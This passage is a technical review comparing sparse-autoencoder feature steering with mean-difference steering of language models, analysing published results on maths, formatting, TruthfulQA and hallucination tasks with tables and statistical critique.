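*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025) tested both methods on the same tasks. To find features for mathematical reasoning, Xie gave Gemma 2 base models problems with and without worked examples in the prompt. Xie looked for features that ranked among the most active at the end of the prompt only when the examples were present, then steered with one of them.

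Constant steering at high strength made the model repeat a single word, so Xie reduced the strength as the answer went on. At generation step t the strength was

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k.

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, it falls from 400 at the first token to about 119 at the second and 50 at the third, and is down to about 3 by the ninth. Steering therefore affects mainly how the answer begins. The results on two sets of maths problems were as follows, counting an answer as correct if its last number was right:

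| Model and test | Unsteered | Mean difference | SAE feature | One word added | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 5.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 16.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SVAMP | 39.6% | 40.3% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 48.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 22.3% | 53.4% | 49.1% | 48.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SVAMP | 64.7% | 54.5% | 68.6% | 67.5% | 80.6% |

Across these and two further tests, the SAE feature beat the mean difference in seven of eight comparisons. In five of the eight, steering with the mean difference did worse than not steering at all.

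The "one word added" column gives the accuracy when the answer starts with a set word, "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one. This accuracy was within 1.1 points of the SAE feature's on all four tests, which suggests that the feature worked mostly by changing the opening word rather than by acting as a direction for reasoning. The mean difference also acted largely through an opening word, making the smaller model begin with "If" and the larger one with "First". The two vectors may therefore have differed mostly in the opening word they produced, and "Since" worked better than "If" on these problems. An operator could set the opening word without any steering.

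Results were mixed on formatting tasks, where the model had to produce a format without being told to. Steering with the mean difference produced valid JSON in 97.6% of cases. Xie also tried three SAE features whose descriptions mentioned JSON, which produced it in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of cases. For lowercase text, the mean difference led by 95.6% to 92.2%, which would be a difference of three answers out of 90. For uppercase text, an SAE feature won by 81.6% to 65.5%. The methods were about equal at making the model reply in a particular language. When the task was to include a specific word, the same features were active with and without the instruction, so Xie had no distinctive feature to steer with. The mean difference can still use small changes spread over many features, and earlier work had used it to gain some control over word inclusion.

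### Many features instead of one

If one SAE feature captures only part of a concept, an operator can add several. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) examined methods that rank features by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples, then combine the top ones, often hundreds. They found that adding more features eventually stopped helping and sometimes made steering worse.

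Liu and colleagues also kept the top 50 features of a 100-feature selection and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked between about 50th and 150th. Some of the 32 random selections steered better than the original. A few would probably do so by luck, but the result at least shows that the ranking isn't a precise guide to which features steer well. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which several features share a concept, and say that only some of those features rank highly. Their method starts with the top-ranked features and, for each one, adds others with similar decoder directions, weighted by similarity.

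The improvement was modest. Over four ranking rules, three tasks and two models, the success rate rose by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. For comparing the two families of methods, the baselines are more informative, because Liu and colleagues also ran the ordinary mean difference and a probe direction. (Their paper calls the mean difference CAA, and uses "Diffmean" for one of the rules for ranking SAE features.) These are the success rates, with the best of the eight SAE selections in the last column:

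| Model and task | Unsteered | Mean difference | Probe | Best SAE selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1% | 60.3% | 42.4% | 60.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5% | 42.5% | 44.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, less toxic text | 62.5% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1% | 63.6% | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 66.9% |
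| Llama-2-7B, less toxic text | 62.8% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 85.3% |

Taking the best of eight attempts gives the SAE methods an advantage, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. All eight SAE selections beat the mean difference in five of the six rows, and none did in the other. This is better evidence for SAE-based steering than either reply on AxBench offers, because both kinds of vector were tested on the same tasks.

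Wu and colleagues steered with one feature per concept, whereas these vectors combine many features chosen with contrastive pairs, so this result is not evidence for the kind of steering that AxBench tested. The vectors closely resemble the mean difference, which is itself a weighted sum of decoder directions plus a remainder. Selecting the features that differ most removes the small terms and the remainder. The gain may therefore come from cleaning up a mean difference rather than from finding readable features for sentiment or toxicity.

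Part of the lead may also come from stronger steering. On the Llama sentiment task, a fluency measure fell from 4.43 without steering to 4.37 with the mean difference, 4.26 with the best SAE selection and 3.95 with another high-scoring SAE selection.

The knowledge-conflict task is the closest of the three to factuality. In it, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, and steering controls which of the two the model follows. But following the requested source more often doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate, since that source may be wrong.

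### Choosing features for their combined effect

Ranking features one at a time ignores the overlap between their decoder directions, so adding one feature can raise or lower many others. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* takes this into account. It begins by measuring how often each feature is active in text with the desired property (p) and in ordinary text (q). The difference between the two for one feature is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

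H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2,

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. If a feature is active in 90% of one set and 10% of the other, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. If it is equally common in both, the divergence is zero.

The method builds the steering vector one feature at a time. At each step it estimates how the vector would change the activity of all the features, and picks the addition that brings their overall pattern closest to that of the target text. It excludes any feature that would move the model too far from a reference set of general text.

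In the main test, the model had to ask a particular type of question about a given topic, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, steering at layer 31 produced the right type 95% of the time on average, compared with 88% for an earlier method of selecting SAE features and 82% for prompting. Most of the lead over prompting came from one of the seven types, questions about scope, where prompting succeeded only 26% of the time. Steering also had an advantage because, for each type, the paper reports results for the steering strength and feature limit that scored best on the test topics themselves, among settings that kept the text fluent.

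The main test doesn't include an ordinary mean-difference direction, so it can't show whether using an SAE was worthwhile. It is only evidence that one way of combining SAE features can beat another.

### Truth is not a topic

Almost every concept in AxBench is something a model can mention. The judge rates whether the concept appears, whether the text reads well and whether the answer addresses the instruction, but none of these ratings directly measures accuracy. Jørgensen and Hansen asked a model steered with a Formula 1 feature for the third verse of a Rick Astley song. It invented lyrics about pole positions and starting grids, and the judge rated the answer 1 on all three scales. The overall score of 1.0 is four times the average for mean-difference steering in the original benchmark. If the concept were "truth", a model could score well by mentioning truth while making a false claim,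 such as that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

Selecting features by output score has a related weakness. A feature scores high by promoting the same 20 tokens in every context, but the tokens that make an answer true depend on the question. A feature that promotes "true" and "fact" could pass the filter without correcting any answers. A feature that did help the model prefer correct answers would probably work through later layers, which the logit lens skips when it produces the token list. That feature might get a low output score, and the filter would remove it.

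The success of the Stack Exchange pipeline may not carry over to factual answers either, because it keeps only the 50 topics for which the SAE has good features. Someone who wants fewer false answers can't switch to another topic if the SAE has no suitable truth feature. The gains on maths problems are also weak evidence about recall, because an opening word that prompts the model to calculate can't supply a missing fact.

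Abstention is more like the concepts in AxBench. Refusals reuse a few phrases, so a feature can promote them in any context, and selecting features by output score might well find one that does. This may partly explain why steering towards "unknown name" reliably raised refusals in the small Gemma model, while attempts to correct wrong answers mostly failed.

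## Which method does better when both are tested on truthfulness or hallucination?

Three methods published in 2025 apply SAE steering specifically to truthfulness or hallucination. In the only comparison aimed at more truthful answers, SAE features scored slightly higher than a mean-difference direction, but the lead is small enough to be due to chance. The SAE method also led in a second comparison, but that experiment gave higher scores for false statements. The main experiments on the third method did not compare it directly with a mean-difference direction.

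### Sparse representation steering on TruthfulQA

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B at layer 10. They used pairs of prompts, a positive one emphasising the desired attribute and a negative one emphasising its opposite, and encoded each prompt's last-token activation with an SAE. They kept the features that were active on at least one positive prompt and no negative prompts (group P), and those with the reverse pattern (group N).

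While the model answers, the method raises every feature in P by k times its average activation on the positive prompts, sets every feature in N to zero, and decodes the result. In the notation used earlier, with m_j for the average activation of feature j on the positive prompts, the edit is

x → x − ε(x) + k Σ_{j in P} m_j d_j − Σ_{j in N} a_j(x) d_j.

The first sum is an ordinary steering vector. The second removes the contribution of the features in N, so it varies from token to token. The term −ε(x) appears because the decoded vector replaces the activation and the method doesn't add the reconstruction error back.

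The test used 200 questions from TruthfulQA. Two open judge models scored each answer, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. The comparison included a mean difference over a set of pairs (CAA) and a difference computed from a single pair:

| Method | True | Informative | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.926 | 0.808 | 0.867 |
| Difference from one pair | 0.928 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
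| Mean difference | 0.932 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| SAE features | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The overall score is the average of the truthfulness and informativeness columns, so a large overall gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model became much more truthful. The mean difference improved the overall score by 0.080, of which about 0.077 came from more informative answers. It raised truthfulness by only 0.006, or roughly one answer in 200. SAE steering raised truthfulness by 0.041, but four-fifths of its overall gain also came from informativeness.

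Still, the gain in informativeness matters because the usual worry with TruthfulQA is that a model will score well by declining to answer. Here, steering made the model answer more fully without making it less truthful. The averages don't show how many answers were both true and informative, but they do set limits. With mean-difference steering, 93.2% of answers were true and 96.1% were informative, so between 89.3% and 93.2% were both. The same calculation gives 73.4 to 80.8% for the unsteered model and 94.5 to 96.7% for SAE steering. These ranges don't overlap, so in this sample both methods increased the share of answers that were true and informative, and SAE features increased it more.

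These percentages are approximate. He, Wang and colleagues say both scores range from −1 to 1, and none of the scores corresponds to a whole number of questions (0.926 × 200 is 185.2), so the judges probably gave graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Converting from a scale of −1 to 1 would change the percentages but not the order of the three methods.

### Could the SAE lead be chance?

SAE steering scored 0.035 higher on truthfulness than mean-difference steering, or seven answers out of 200. Assuming the scores are shares of true answers and the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.022, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.08, which includes zero. SAE steering's lead on informativeness, 0.017, is about one standard error. Mean-difference steering raised informativeness from 0.808 to 0.961, a change of almost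 five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for that rise.

Both methods answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more sensitive than comparing their averages. The published averages would fit a case where SAE steering got seven questions right that the mean difference got wrong, and none the other way around. Chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 1.6% of the time. The averages would also fit a split of ten to three, but chance would produce one at least that lopsided about 9% of the time.

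The choice of steering strength adds to the uncertainty. He, Wang and colleagues searched for the best multiplier between 0 and 200 in steps of 10, and they don't describe a separate set of questions for this search. If they used the test questions, the best of the 21 settings may have scored well partly by chance. With 21 equally good settings and independent errors, the best score would be about 0.03 too high. Neighbouring strengths will produce similar answers to the same questions, so the true inflation should be smaller. It would apply to both methods if both had the same search, so it would affect the comparison with the unsteered model more than the comparison between the two methods.

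The grid could have put the mean difference at a disadvantage, because its lowest non-zero setting is ten times the natural strength of an unscaled mean difference. This wouldn't matter if the researchers had first divided the vector by its length, but their description of the method doesn't mention doing so.

A second experiment in the paper gives some idea of how robust the truthfulness gain is. He, Wang and colleagues combined the edits for safety, fairness and truthfulness into one, by adding the three vectors for the mean difference and by merging the selected features for the SAE method. On the truthfulness questions the results were as follows:

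| Method | True | Informative | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.926 | 0.808 | 0.867 |
| Mean difference, combined | 0.928 | 0.886 | 0.907 |
| SAE features, combined | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.933 |

The SAE method's gain in truthfulness shrank from 0.041 to 0.009, which is less than two answers in 200, while most of its gain in informativeness persisted. Either the other two goals interfered with truthfulness or the original gain was partly luck. Repeating the single-goal test on the remaining 617 TruthfulQA questions, at the strengths already chosen, would help distinguish these explanations.

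### The missing control

SAE steering changed the activation in three ways at once, while mean-difference steering only added a vector. One of these changes, the loss of the reconstruction error, is unrelated to truthfulness. It happens on every question and would happen even if P and N were empty.

The natural control is to run the model on activations that the SAE has encoded and decoded with no features changed. He, Wang and colleagues don't report one. Their search includes k = 0, but that setting still zeroes the features in N, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of reconstruction. If reconstruction alone made the model more talkative, some of the apparent steering effect would come from the autoencoder. If it made the model worse, the selected features must have helped more than the scores suggest.

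Reconstruction error may have a sizable effect. Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, ran a related method on the same model family with and without adding the error back. Without it, performance fluctuated across layers, particularly the earlier ones. Both groups also used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 to steer the instruction-tuned version. Bayat and colleagues found that these SAEs transferred well, though they acknowledge that the mismatch may add some reconstruction error.

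The SAE method did produce fewer grammar errors than the two difference methods. On the truthfulness questions, an automatic checker found 0.978 errors per hundred tokens without steering, 1.014 with SAE features, 1.257 with the mean difference and 1.563 with the single-pair difference. Averaged over the three domains, the figures were 0.872, 0.951, 1.181 and 1.256, in the same order. (The paper's prose gives 0.782 for the unsteered average, but the three values in its table average 0.872.) More precise SAE features would produce this pattern, but so would an overly strong mean difference.

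### Sparse activation steering for factuality and hallucination

Bayat and colleagues built their vectors from the multiple-choice datasets that Panickssery and colleagues had used for CAA. For the positive and negative examples separately, they kept the features active on at least a set share of the examples, usually 70%, and averaged each feature's activation over the examples where it was active. They dropped any feature that met this threshold in both sets, then subtracted the negative averages from the positive ones. This gives each SAE feature a weight v_j, and most of the weights are zero.

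To steer, they add λv_j to the activation of each feature, apply the SAE's activation function again, decode, and add back the reconstruction error. Everything the edit doesn't touch cancels, leaving

x → x + Σ_j [σ(a_j(x) + λv_j) − a_j(x)] d_j,

where σ is the activation function, which sets negative and very small values to zero. Without σ, this would be the addition of a fixed vector, λ Σ_j v_j d_j, and the SAE would have no further role once the vector was built. With σ, the effect depends on the input. Suppose the method subtracts 5 from a feature. If its activation is 8, it falls to 3. If it is 3, it stops at zero, and if the feature is inactive, nothing happens. A mean-difference vector would subtract the same amount in all three cases, and could push the activation somewhere the model never normally goes.

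The researchers tested seven behaviours, including factuality and hallucination, on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The hallucination vector points towards hallucinating, so reducing hallucination requires a negative λ. On held-out questions, they measured how much steering changed the probability of the matching answer letter. Steering moved the probabilities in both directions, and raising λ from 1 to 2 made the shifts larger. Using only the positive half of the vectors weakened the effect, so suppressing the features of the opposite behaviour added to the effect of raising the desired features.

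GPT-4o rated each written answer from 0 to 9 for how strongly it showed the target behaviour. The scores generally rose with λ. They rose more when the answer began with "The answer is:", and most when the model could also see the two options. The vectors came from two-option questions, so the effect was strongest in the format closest to their training data. It was weakest in the format an operator would use to reduce made-up facts in ordinary conversation.

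Bayat and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, measuring the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Subtracting the hallucination vector or adding the refusal vector increased that probability, while steering at extreme strengths lowered it. This is evidence that an SAE-based vector can make a model assign less probability to common misconceptions. Like other multiple-choice results, it is weaker evidence about what the model would write in open-ended answers.

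The researchers also find that the vector for refusing and the vector for not hallucinating share features, and they conclude that steering a model to refuse can suppress hallucination. In a two-option test the model can't refuse, so refusals don't explain the gain there. In open conversation, however, the same vector could reduce hallucinations by making the model decline more questions.

The researchers also tested steering on MMLU, an exam-style test that they reduced to 570 two-option questions. Steering towards "myopic reward", a preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later, improved the results in some cases. This preference seems unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of subjects like chemistry or law. More likely, steering changed how the model chose between two letters, and the small gains on TruthfulQA could have a similar cause.

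The main experiments compare this method with versions of itself and with the unsteered model. An ordinary mean difference from the same pairs would have been easy to add, because the method already records the activations needed to compute it. Without that comparison, the results show that the SAE version works to some degree, but not that the SAE is responsible for any improvement over CAA.

### Both sides of the comparison use labels

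Both groups chose their SAE features using labelled contrastive examples, much like those needed to compute a mean difference. The experiments therefore test whether it is better to take the contrast in SAE features or in raw activations, not whether supervised directions work better than features a network discovered by itself.

The two SAE methods also filter the contrast differently. This table applies their rules to four invented features, taking truthful examples as the positive side. Sparse representation steering has k = 1 here, and sparse activation steering uses the 70% threshold:

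| Feature's activation | Weight in mean difference | Sparse representation steering | Sparse activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on all truthful examples, 4 on all untruthful ones | 6 | Dropped | Dropped |
| 10 on 71% of truthful examples and on 69% of untruthful ones | 0.2 | Dropped | 10 |
| 10 on 2% of truthful examples, never on untruthful ones | 0.2 | 0.2 | Dropped |
| 10 on 90% of truthful examples, never on untruthful ones | 9 | 9 | 10 |

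The methods differ on every feature except the last, which is an almost perfect marker for truthful examples. The first feature is more than twice as active on truthful examples, but both SAE methods leave it out because it is also active on untruthful ones. The second barely distinguishes the two sets, but sparse activation steering gives it full weight because it falls just above the threshold on one and just below it on the other. The third was active on two prompts out of a hundred and would still enter the vector in sparse representation steering, although He, Wang and colleagues describe their selected features as consistently active.

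How often such cases occur depends on the data. Bayat and colleagues found that keeping the features shared by both sides made little difference because those features' weights mostly cancelled, so cases like the first row were probably uncommon in their datasets. Still, two methods that both steer "in SAE space" can build quite different vectors from the same examples, and a good result for one is weak evidence that the other works.

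Either filter will also keep features for a confound such as formality. With an SAE, researchers can inspect the list and remove them, but neither method does this automatically.

A test of unlabelled steering would choose a feature by its written description, as Wu and colleagues did for general concepts on AxBench, and check whether it made answers more accurate. Neither group tried this for truthfulness. Bayat and colleagues say they avoided it because descriptions lose information when a feature responds to more than one thing, and because there may be several kinds of hallucination, which a single feature is unlikely to cover.

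### SAE-SSV and the direction it scored

The clearest numerical lead for an SAE method comes from He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, a separate group from the one behind sparse representation steering. Their method also uses labels, and it trains the steering vector instead of only averaging. They first rank SAE features by how well each separates the two classes and keep the top 128. They then train 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the data, average their weights, and keep the features with the largest average weights. The steering vector can be non-zero only on those features. It starts as the difference between the two classes' average SAE activations, and training adjusts it to reduce the loss

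‖z′ − μ⁺‖² − ‖z′ − μ⁻‖² + (language-modelling loss) + β (sum of absolute weights).

Here z is the list of SAE activations for a training example, v is the vector in training, z′ = z + v, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average SAE activations of the target class and the opposite class. The first two terms appear to pull each example towards one centre and away from the other. When expanded, however, the squared length of z′ cancels, and what remains is

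−2 z′·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) + constant.

Moving v along μ⁺ − μ⁻ reduces this fastest, so this part of the training pushes v along the mean difference in the selected SAE features. The language-modelling loss, which penalises degraded text, and the penalty on large weights stop v from growing without limit and can change its direction. SAE-SSV is therefore closer to a pruned and adjusted mean difference than its description as a supervised alternative suggests.

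For the truthfulness task, the data came from TruthGen, a set of paired factual and counterfactual statements. He, Jin and colleagues state that all methods steered from factual to hallucinated content. The success rate is the share of outputs that GPT-4o-mini judged to contain something false, so a higher number means more falsehood:

| Model | Mean difference (CAA) | Inference-Time Intervention | SAE-SSV |
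|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7% | 31.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.8% | 21.4% | 27.2% |

SAE-SSV produced the most false content in every model, by 2.9 to 7.1 percentage points over the better of these two baselines. The paper's summary describes this as an advantage in truthfulness steering, and a reader could easily mistake the table for a ranking of how well each method makes a model truthful.

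In the published examples, steering clearly pushed the model away from factual answers. Asked whether the Hubble Space Telescope observes distant objects, the unsteered model correctly answered yes. The steered model called the statement false and said the telescope was underwater, where there would be less "space noise". Asked about the first text message, which an engineer sent in 1992, the steered model first claimed not to know and then gave the year as 1993. The researchers present both results as successes because they were trying to make the model less factual.

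The judge's instructions made success fairly easy in the truthfulness task. The judge only had to decide whether the output contained any false content, including errors unrelated to the question, so a model that answered correctly and then got a minor detail wrong would count as successfully steered. In the tasks on sentiment and political views, an output had to show the target attribute, stay on the subject and read as meaningful text.

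In one published output, the model steered at strength 10 was asked whether the Tibetan plateau is the highest in the world. It answered yes, then described the plateau as a large lake. In another, steered at strength 5, it gave Mount Everest a height of 5,645 metres, more than 3,000 metres too low. In the Tibetan example, the vector made the surrounding text unreliable without reversing the model's answer.

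### Why success at causing errors doesn't show the reverse

Reversing a vector that produces falsehoods can yield one that produces truths if the vector represents truth and the model uses it in both directions. Marks and Tegmark changed verdicts from true to false and from false to true. But a vector can cause errors for several other reasons, and reversing it would then do little good.

One such reason is that an edit can damage the model, and there are many more ways to make a correct answer wrong than to make a wrong one correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about years, each with 20 plausible answers, and gets 60 right. An edit then makes it pick a different year at random every time. All 60 correct answers become wrong, while only about 2 of the 40 wrong answers become right. The edit would look like a powerful hallucination vector, but no opposite edit would repair the 40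 errors.

SAE-SSV's results on a second dataset suggest that damage played a large part. He, Jin and colleagues applied the vector to TruthfulQA using Llama 3.1 8B and sorted the outputs into three groups:

| Output on TruthfulQA | Unsteered | Steered with SAE-SSV |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the intended falsehood | 32.4% | 48.9% |
| Stays factual | 57.8% | 9.8% |
| Incoherent, repetitive or off the task | 9.8% | 41.3% |

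Factual answers fell by 48 percentage points, while hallucinations rose by 16.5 points and disordered text by 31.5. The researchers conclude that the direction generalises strongly, but about two-thirds of the change was a loss of coherence. If the direction had isolated truth, most of the lost factual answers should have become fluent false ones.

Reconstruction error may also have contributed to this result. As described, the method puts the decoded vector straight back into the model without restoring the reconstruction error. Any resulting harm would lower the SAE's score on a test of truthfulness, but could raise it on a test that rewards false content. An unsteered pass through the autoencoder is therefore an even more important control for this experiment than for the TruthfulQA experiment by He, Wang and colleagues.

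A vector might also make the model contradict whatever the prompt states. The examples ask whether a true statement is correct, so a model that disagrees will always say something false. The Hubble answer, which opens by declaring the statement false, is consistent with this kind of vector. Reversing the vector would make the model agree, so it would look more truthful on true statements but would also confirm a user's false ones. Including false statements in the test would show whether the vector affects truthfulness or only agreement.

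Even a vector that does represent truth can suppress a fact the model has learned but can't supply one it never learned. Similarly, the earlier experiment in which Vicentino removed 200 features and made answers worse shows that the features matter, but not that strengthening them would help.

A better test would be simple to run with the same data. The researchers could swap the two classes, train SAE-SSV to steer towards factual statements, and count how many of the unsteered model's errors it corrected. The unsteered Llama model hallucinated on 32.4% of TruthfulQA questions, which leaves room for improvement. If SAE-SSV still beat CAA on this test, its lead would be relevant to factuality.

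### Hallucinations that contradict the input

All these tests use questions about the world. Steering should more easily prevent errors that contradict the input, such as a summary that misstates the document's date. The correct information is already in the input, so the vector only needs to make the model rely more on the input and less on its own expectations. That behaviour is also much the same for every document, whereas the correction to a wrong birthplace is different for every person.

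The closest comparison of the two methods on this point is Liu, Wang and Zou's knowledge-conflict task. The mean difference and the best SAE selection both improved on the unsteered models by around 20 points or more, a much larger change than either kind of steering achieved in truthfulness on TruthfulQA. The scores measure different things, but they are consistent with the idea that choosing between two available answers is easier than producing a missing one.

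The argument also applies to models that describe images or transcribe speech. A captioning model may mention a fork that isn't in the photograph because forks usually lie beside plates. Since the image contains the evidence that there is no fork, a vector that gave the image more influence could remove the fork from the caption.

The output is also easier to check, because a grader can compare a caption with a list of the objects in the picture. But a model can still improve its score by leaving things out, as it can by abstaining on trivia questions. If a caption named six objects that were in the picture and two that weren't, and steering cut these to three and one, it would halve the number of invented objects but also lose three correct details. A comparison between SAE features and mean differences on images or speech would need to also count the correct details that remain.

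## Can a sparse autoencoder improve a mean-difference direction?

A mean-difference direction includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples, so a sparse autoencoder might improve it by showing which parts are unrelated to the target. Methods that filter the direction this way usually steer somewhat better than the unfiltered direction, but some of the gains are very small. None of the tests measures whether the model gives fewer false answers, and the only test that covers hallucination steers the model towards hallucinating.

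Mayne and colleagues show why encoding a steering vector with the SAE, deleting the unwanted features and decoding the rest doesn't work. They encoded their corrigibility vector and, as a control, a vector of zeros. The most active feature had an activation of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros, and the second had 36.3 and 35.9. These activations come mostly from the encoder's bias terms, which offset components that almost every activation contains. Subtracting one average from another removes those components, and making the steering vector longer doesn't restore them. The methods below encode ordinary activations instead.

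### Amplifying the features that separate the two sides

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, build a vector as follows:

1. Record the activation at the last token of each positive and negative example, and encode it with the SAE.
2. Score each feature by its difference in averages relative to its variance, as described earlier, and select the top k features.
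3. In every example, multiply the selected features' activations by m, leave the others unchanged, decode, and add back the reconstruction error.
4. Compute the mean difference, or train a probe, on these altered activations.

Since only the selected features change, the new mean difference is

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ_{selected j} Δa_j d_j,

where v is the original mean difference and Δa_j is the difference in feature j's average activation. Despite its name, the method doesn't remove anything from v. It makes the selected features larger relative to everything else, and with m between 10 and 100 they can easily dominate.

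The six concepts were sycophancy, corrigibility, a preference for immediate rewards, positive Amazon reviews, left-leaning political speech and positive tweets. None concerns truth. Sycophancy comes closest, but there the aim was to make the model agree with the user even at the expense of the truth. The table gives the rise in successful answers over the unsteered model, in percentage points:

| Concept | Llama 3.1 8B, mean difference | Llama 3.1 8B, amplified | Gemma 2 2B, mean difference | Gemma 2 2B, amplified |
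|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Immediate rewards | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
| Political speech | 20 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Tweets | −2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Zhao and colleagues put the gain from amplification at 4 to 16 points. Llama's gains fall in that range, except for a gain of 2 points on corrigibility. Gemma's changes ranged from −2 to +4 points and averaged 1. Some scores had little room to improve. Without steering, Llama already gave 34 corrigible answers out of 50, so no vector could have added more than 32 points, and Gemma's score for political answers reached the maximum with both vectors. Probe directions gained more from amplification than mean differences did, by an average of 9 points on Llama and nearly 4 on Gemma.

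With 50 test prompts per concept, each answer is worth 2 points, so most of these gains amount to three answers or fewer. The amplified vector also had a tuning advantage on Llama, where Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations of k and m (seven values of k and five of m) that the plain mean difference didn't have. They don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing among these combinations, so part of the gain may be luck. The largest k was 50,000, or 38% of the dictionary, which is a very weak filter.

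Another experiment gives some support to the selection rule. When Zhao and colleagues amplified features outside the top k, steering usually got worse, though it sometimes worked about as well as before.

### Removing features by their descriptions

A statistical score can't tell a feature for the target from a feature for a confound that separates the examples equally well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, use the features' written descriptions instead. They worked with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and 50 contrastive pairs per concept:

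1. Compute the ordinary mean difference v.
2. List the features that are more active on the positive examples than on the negative ones.
3. Ask GPT-4o-mini whether each feature's description relates to the concept.
4. Combine the decoder directions of the unrelated features into a "noise" vector, weighting each by its average activation on the positive examples.
5. Search the rest of the dictionary for features with descriptions similar to the related ones, check them with the language model, and average their decoder directions into a "useful" vector.
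6. Steer with α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful.

For hallucination, GPT-4o-mini judged 88 features unrelated and only 2 related, and the search added 16 more. The researchers then steered towards hallucination on 50 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers:

| Steering vector | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Mean difference | 10% |
| Mean difference, noise subtracted | 12% |
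| Mean difference, useful features added | 16% |
| Both changes | 18% |

Subtracting the noise therefore produced one more false answer in 50, and both changes together produced four more. The difference of four could be due to chance. Even if the refined vector caused every error that the plain one did, a four-to-none split would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. The test also couldn't have shown a reduction in hallucination, because the unsteered model hallucinated on only one question.

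The paper's only printed hallucination example casts some doubt on the scoring. The question was whether the Spanish founded their first American settlement on the island of Neverland in 1493. Both steered models answered that Neverland is fictional and named Hispaniola instead. The model steered with the refined vector dated that settlement to 1498, and the researchers counted its answer as a successful hallucination. They counted the answer from the model steered with the mean difference as accurate, although it said that Columbus's men founded La Navidad in December 1493, a year after the actual date.

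Across all five concepts, subtracting the noise raised the success rate by an average of 3.6 points, and adding useful features raised it by 7.2. Most of the benefit came from adding features that the contrastive pairs had missed.

Subtraction may have helped so little because of how the method weights the noise. Suppose one unrelated feature averages 10 on the positive examples and 9 on the negative ones, and another averages 2 and 0. They contribute 1 and 2 to the mean difference, so a filter should remove those amounts. But the noise vector weights them by their activation on the positive examples, 10 and 2, and scales the weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.83 and 0.17. At the strengths used for hallucination (α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 6), the first feature goes from 3 to −2 and the second from 6 to 5, so the method reverses the first confound and leaves most of the second. The method also leaves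 out features that are more active on the negative examples, which made up about half of the active features in Mayne and colleagues' vector.

Wang and colleagues tuned four settings for each concept, and for corrigibility they report scores across different values of two of them, α₂ and α₃. The mean difference scored 86%. The refined vector scored 98% at its best and averaged 90.4% over the 25 combinations in their table. Some of those combinations may really be better than others, but someone who couldn't tune on the test questions should expect a gain closer to 4 points than 12.

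### Choosing a vector by its predicted effect

Steering with a feature may produce text that doesn't match the feature's description, even when that description is correct. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on the month in dates such as "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years, which normally come after the month.

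Their method, SAE-targeted steering, therefore chooses a vector by what it makes the model write. They took 50,000 decoder directions from a large SAE and steered with each in turn, at a strength that raised the model's prediction loss by a fixed amount. They then ran the steered text back through the model, measured the average activation of every feature in a smaller SAE, and subtracted the averages for unsteered text. A linear function fitted to these results predicts the effects of any steering vector x:

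ŷ = xM + b.

Column M_j describes how x affects feature j, and b describes changes that tend to occur whatever the vector. To raise feature j, the method uses

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖,

scaled to length 1. The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature j, and the second counteracts the common side effects. Nothing in the formula explicitly holds the other features still. Chalnev and colleagues also tried solving for a vector that would raise only the target, but it scored much worse, at 0.12 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

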